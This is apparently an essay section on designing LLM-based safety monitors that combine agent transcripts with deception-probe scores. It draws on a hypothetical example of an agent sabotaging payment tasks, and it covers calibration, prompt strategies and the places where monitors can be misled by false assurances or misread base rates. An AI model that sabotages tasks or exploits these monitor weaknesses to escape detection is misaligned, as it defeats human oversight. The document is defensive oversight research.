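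There is little evidence on whether language models reason better with counts than with percentages. *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases* (2025) describes an informal test in which two chatbots had to solve a puzzle about a hidden card using natural frequencies, which are counts of cases. Gemini changed some of its wording but kept arguing in percentages, and reached the right answer by a wrong argument. ChatGPT solved the puzzle with Bayes' theorem and then again with 1,000 imagined cases. A monitor that can do the arithmetic in either format may gain nothing from counts. Counts are still a sensible default because they show how much data a rate is based on. A rate of 50% could come from one case in two or from 50 in 100.

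### Stating the base rate and the probe's reliability

A monitor may respond far too strongly to a stated base rate. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six small open-weight models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and told them that either 20% or 80% were AI-written. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds that a text is AI-written by 16, so it should add 2.77 to the log-odds a model gives for each text. Before post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, the models' log-odds shifted by only 6% to 51% of that amount. After post-training, five of the six models shifted by 130% to 390% of it.

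The wording of the base rate mattered too. The post-trained Gemma 3 4B's log-odds moved by 10.65 when the sentence gave the AI share first, equivalent to a rise of about 42,000-fold in the odds, but by 5.61 when it gave the human share first. Part of the overreaction arose because post-trained models gave more extreme log-odds in general. Laubrock read the log-odds from the probabilities of the next word, so a monitor that writes out its reasoning might behave differently.

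If a monitor misuses the base rate, the developer can leave it out of the prompt and adjust the monitor's output for it afterwards. A change in the base rate shifts the log-odds of every transcript by the same amount, so a program can make this adjustment exactly. The monitor's output will probably still reflect some implicit base rate, but if that rate is the same for every transcript, a constant fitted to labelled cases will correct for it.

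Models can also respond too weakly to information about reliability. Yang and colleagues attached labels to false search results and told six models to take the labels into account. Without labels, the models adopted 75.4% of the false results. They adopted 73.7% of those labeled with a reliability of 0.95 and 71.5% of those labeled 0.10. If they had read 0.10 as a one-in-ten chance of being right, they should have rejected most of the results with that label. Verbal labels had a slightly larger effect, with adoption rates of 74.9% for "High" and 70.3% for "Low". Labels naming the source as Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X reduced adoption to between 71.1% and 72.4%, about as much as the numeric labels did.

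A word such as "Low" can't replace a probe's error rates, because the monitor can't work out from it how much to adjust its judgment. A developer could give both, for example by adding "weak evidence" after the error rates, and test whether the monitor then adjusts by a more suitable amount.

### A sample score note

The note below applies these ideas to the Cabo transcript. It is an untested proposal, and its counts come from the earlier invented example in which a probe flagged 278 of 10,000 transcripts.

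> A probe measured how closely the agent's activations resemble those of models making statements they believe to be false. Higher scores mean a closer resemblance. The score is not the probability of sabotage. This transcript scored in the upper of two bands. Of 278 transcripts of this agent's payment tasks in November, all flagged by the same probe, 80 contained sabotage and 198 did not. In each group, 50 transcripts scored in the upper band. These counts cover only flagged transcripts, so the fact that the probe also flagged this one for review is not additional evidence. Steps 9, 31 and 32 scored above this transcript's average, but sabotage can also occur in steps that scored below it.

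The monitor can calculate from these counts that a score in the upper band raises the probability of sabotage from 29% to 50%, before taking the text into account. The last paragraph follows the earlier suggestion of showing only relative scores. A developer who wants to add the base rate later can replace the counts with "63 in 100" and "25 in 100", which don't reveal how common sabotage is in the queue.

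The note's counts cover all flagged transcripts, so they don't account for overlap between the probe and the monitor. If the monitor has already rated the transcript without the score, a program could instead use counts from transcripts with similar ratings. In some of those groups, an upper-band score might be no more common among bad transcripts than among harmless ones, and the note would then show that the score adds nothing to the monitor's rating.

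### Telling the monitor to be sceptical

Liu and Gao were mainly trying to stop false assurances from misleading an auditor. The table shows how each of their eight strategies changed the share of vulnerable functions that deepseek-chat found when its notes contained a false assurance that a check existed. They tried four on their first set of functions and the other four on a separate development set.

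| Strategy | Set | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reword assurances as claims to verify | First | +18 |
| Tell the model to quote the code before relying on a note | First | +11 |
| Remove all assurances and keep the warnings | First | No effect |
| Print the cited lines of code beside each note | First | No effect |
| Check the claims in a separate call and show which ones the code contradicts | Development | +13 |
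| Check the claims in a separate call and leave out the contradicted ones | Development | +6 |
| Have the model judge the code before it sees the notes | Development | +5 |
| Have the model judge first, then show it the checked notes | Development | +6 |

Rewording the assurances helped less on new functions than on the first set. On the first set, the model caught 16 vulnerable functions it had previously missed and missed one it had previously caught. On 66 functions from a new sample, it gained ten and lost five, which raised the detection rate from 38% to 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. False assurances did slightly less harm in the new sample, so there was less to recover. Liu and Gao also attribute the smaller gain to having picked the best of four strategies on the first set.

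Printing the cited lines did not help, even though they contradicted the false notes. This suggests that a monitor may not detect a conflict just because the relevant evidence is next to the score.

Removing assurances lowered detection by 10 points when they were true and relevant. A developer who worries that low probe scores make a monitor check transcripts less carefully might likewise hide them and show only high ones. The monitor would then lose the correct reassurance that low scores often provide. If it were told about the rule, it could also infer that the score was low whenever the prompt didn't include one.

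Yang and colleagues found modest benefits from instructions to their agents. The table gives averages for six models.

| Instruction | False search results adopted | Accuracy with correct search results | False code results adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 94.2% | 40.2% |
| Compare the result with your own knowledge | 67.6% | 90.9% | 31.2% |
| Verify conflicting results with more tool calls | 70.0% | 94.2% | 30.4% |
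| Report conflicts to the user | 72.0% | 93.3% | 38.6% |

Telling agents to compare search results with their existing knowledge reduced adoption of false results the most, but it also led them to reject some correct ones. Telling them to verify results did not have this side effect, but verification requires another tool to call. A monitor with a single probe score has nothing comparable unless the developer lets it request scores for individual steps or consult a second detector.

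General warnings about bias can reduce accuracy. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such prompts on GPT-4o-mini and two other older models. The prompts strongly reduced the models' tendency to pick the first option in a list, but lowered accuracy by 4.4% on a group of judgement problems that included base-rate neglect and anchoring. A direct warning to disregard earlier marks had also failed to stop those marks from lowering the one GPT-4.1 gave a summary.

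### Reading the transcript before seeing the score

If the monitor reads the transcript first, a low score can't make it skip the reading. In Liu and Gao's version, the model gave a verdict on the code, then reconsidered that verdict in a second turn with the notes. This was the only strategy that made true notes useful, with a statistically significant 5-point rise in accuracy when the model saw all of them. Accuracy also rose by 5 points with false assurances, less than half the gain from the separate check.

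The model may have read the code carefully in its first turn and still accepted the false assurance in the second. Giving a first verdict doesn't make a model check evidence that arrives later.

People behave similarly. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals and choose a replacement for it. A simulated AI suggested a replacement, with an explanation, and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice immediately. Others saw it only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

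When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its advice immediately chose its wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for the other three groups combined. Those three groups did not differ significantly from one another, so the study doesn't show that deciding first in particular caused the improvement. Over-reliance also remained high. With wrong advice, the three groups chose the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had no AI. Across all meals, whether the advice was right or wrong, the three groups were no more accurate than participants who saw the advice immediately.

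The AI in the meal task proposed an answer, while the notes described individual lines of code, so the two experiments measured different things. But in both, judging first left much of the harm from misleading information in place. Judging first may still be worthwhile for a monitor, because the first rating is independent of the score and can go into a formula. The developer then has to decide whether to include the first rating in the second prompt. Gemma 3 12B was much less willing to change an answer it could see, so including the rating could make the monitor rely too little on the score instead of too much.

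### Checking claims in a separate call

Liu and Gao's final strategy checked the notes in a separate call before the audit. That call compared each claim with the code and quoted the line that settled it. The audit prompt then listed the confirmed notes and, separately, the claims that the code contradicted. In the single test on unseen functions, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 54% to 66% when the notes contained false assurances. The model flagged 23 functions it had missed before and missed six it had flagged. Its accuracy with true notes did not change. The number of answers that disputed a note rose from 56 to 114 out of 141.

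The result for qwen-plus was less clear. Its detection rate rose from 78% to 84%, which was not statistically significant, and it did not dispute notes more often. With true notes, the share of vulnerable functions it found fell by 5 percentage points, which was also not significant. The strategy succeeded with one of the two models, which makes it the most promising of the eight but not yet dependable. It also doubles the number of calls, although the checking call is short.

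In development, telling the auditor that the code contradicted a claim worked better than silently removing the claim. An explicit contradiction points the auditor to the operation where a check is missing, which it would otherwise have no particular reason to examine.

To use this method with a probe, a developer first has to turn the score into something that can be checked, because a separate call can't refute a score of 0.02. The call could examine the steps that scored highest. For step 32 of the Cabo transcript, it could check whether the user named the payee and approved the amount, with a quotation required for each answer. The monitor would then receive a finding such as "the user's request does not mention this payee" along with the probe's result. This is untested, and it does not help with sabotage in steps the probe overlooks, so the monitor still has to read the whole transcript.

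The checker can make errors too. In one case, deepseek-chat rejected nearly half of the true concerns about code. The monitor should therefore be given the quoted evidence as well as the checker's conclusion, and a developer should measure how many true alarms the checker rejects.

### Correcting the final rating

A program can correct a monitor's ratings without changing how the monitor reads transcripts. The developer collects labelled transcripts from the monitor's queue, has the monitor rate them with the detector score shown, and counts how often transcripts in each rating range are labelled bad. Suppose 1,000 transcripts give these results.

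| Monitor's rating | Transcripts | Bad transcripts | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 600 | 12 | 2% |
| 21 to 50 | 250 | 20 | 8% |
| 51 to 80 | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| 81 to 100 | 50 | 30 | 60% |

A rating of 70 now becomes a probability of 25%, which is above the earlier 5% threshold for a review but below the 50% threshold for stopping the agent. The margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. Platt scaling uses a smooth curve instead of bands and needs fewer labels. Isotonic regression chooses the bands from the data and never gives a higher rating a lower probability.

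None of these methods can separate two transcripts that the monitor rates the same. Suppose a monitor relies too much on the probe and rates two transcripts at 70. The first has a high probe score and innocent text, and the second has a low probe score and suspicious text. The table gives both a probability of 25%, even if the correct figures are 10% for the first and 40% for the second.

Adding the score to the correction can fix this:

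corrected log-odds = a + b × (log-odds of the final rating) + c × (log of the score's likelihood ratio)

The likelihood ratio here has to allow for overlap. If the monitor already gives the score its proper weight, c is 0, because the final rating includes everything the score can contribute. If the monitor's ratings are otherwise accurate but it gives the score only 0.4 of its proper weight, b is 1 and c is 0.6, which supplies the rest. If it gives the score 1.5 times its proper weight, c is −0.5. The developer therefore doesn't need to make the monitor weight the score correctly, as long as the weighting error is about the same on every transcript.

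Random variation in the ratings is a separate problem, and averaging reduces it. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had language models score four answers to each of 1,753 questions and checked whether the best answer scored highest. With one call per answer, GPT-5.4 did so on 71.7% of the questions. Adding a scored example answer to the prompt to anchor the scale raised this by only 1 to 2 points. Adding a one-sentence criterion suited to the task raised it by 3 points, and averaging eight calls raised it by nearly 10. With eight calls averaged, the scored example brought no further benefit.

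Ties counted as failures, so part of the gain from averaging came from breaking them. The experiment also measured ranking, not calibration. Still, it suggests that a developer should average a few ratings and describe the misbehaviour precisely before spending much effort on scored examples.

### Training the monitor to use the score

Recalibration corrects errors that follow a regular pattern. Training might also teach a monitor to recognise when the pattern doesn't apply, for example when an honest confession has set off a deception probe. The developer would show the monitor labelled transcripts with their real detector scores and reward it according to how well the probability it reports matches the label.

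The reward should use a *proper scoring rule*, under which a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true probability. One such rule is the Brier score, which gives a penalty of (p − y)², where p is the reported probability and y is 1 for a bad transcript and 0 for a harmless one. Suppose 30% of transcripts with a particular combination of text and score are bad. A monitor that reports 30% has an average penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.27 if it reports 5% and 0.37 if it reports 70%. If training rewarded only the right yes-or-no verdict, reports of 5% and 30% would get the same reward, so training would not teach the monitor how much a score should change its estimate.

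No published results show that this works for probe scores, and related attempts have been disappointing. Yang and colleagues trained three open-weight models in several ways to handle false search results. Training the models to imitate successful answers, including some that resisted false results, made Qwen3-30B adopt false results less often but made the other two adopt them more often. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers had the same mixed effect. Training on pairs of responses, with the one that resisted the false result marked as better, reduced adoption in all three models, but by at most 4.7 points. The model with the largest reduction also became 1.7 points less accurate when the search results were correct.

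These methods rewarded answers rather than probabilities, so they don't rule out the proposal. Every pair of responses in their training data contained a false result, so the better response always resisted it. A monitor trained only on misleading probe scores could likewise learn to ignore the probe. The training data should contain right and wrong scores in realistic proportions, and some transcripts without a score so that the monitor keeps learning to judge transcripts on its own. If half of the training transcripts contain sabotage, the monitor will learn to expect it far too often, and its log-odds will need the usual base-rate correction.

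Yang and colleagues also tried steering, which changes a model's activations while it writes. They added a direction that separated false code results from correct ones. At a low strength, Qwen3-30B adopted fewer false results and gave more correct answers. The other two models adopted fewer false results without a similar gain in accuracy, and at the highest strength all three became less accurate even when the code results were correct. Recalibration is the better starting point because it can't damage the monitor's reading of the transcript and doesn't require access to the monitor's weights.

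### When the calibration needs repeating

An update to the monitor can invalidate a correction in ways that are easy to miss. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of language models score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was slightly more generous than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more generous on strong ones. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific justification for each.

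Recalibration can correct a general shift like Qwen's. It can't fully correct Gemma's, because the new version ranked the proposals differently, and it can't recover distinctions that were lost in Mistral's scores. Even when the shift is fairly simple, recalibration may only partly correct it. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 disagreed at the decision threshold on 33% of proposals, and isotonic regression reduced this to 19%.

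Zhang and Yang propose that developers test a new version with about 200 calls on labelled reference cases before using it. The developer first checks whether the scores bunch at one value, which would rule out the new version. If the ranking of the cases has changed more than it would between two runs of the same version, the developer keeps the old version or rescores everything with the new one. If only the general level of the scores has shifted, recalibration is enough. Zhang and Yang set the exact limits after seeing some of their data, but the rule gave sensible diagnoses for two later pairs of models.

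For a monitor that sees probe scores, the reference set should include the same transcripts with a high score, a low score and no score. Otherwise, the check would miss a new version that gave the probe twice as much weight but rated transcripts as before when it saw no score. A new prompt needs the same check as a new model. When Zhang and Yang reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, Mistral-Small 3.2's scores spread out again, though still less than the previous version's.

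A new probe changes what every score means, so the developer has to recount the error rates in the score note and refit the correction. If the monitored model stays the same, the developer can reuse the old labelled transcripts by running them through the model again and applying the new probe. An update to the monitored model changes its activations and behaviour, so the developer also needs new transcripts.

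Changes in traffic are harder to notice because no component has changed. If an agent that used to handle payments starts managing servers, both the probe and the monitor may flag more harmless transcripts. The reference set can't reveal this, since it contains only the old tasks. To detect it, people have to regularly label a small random sample of new transcripts, including some that neither the probe nor the monitor flagged. A trained monitor needs the same checks. If it has learned the faults of an old probe, recalibration may not be enough and the developer may have to retrain it.
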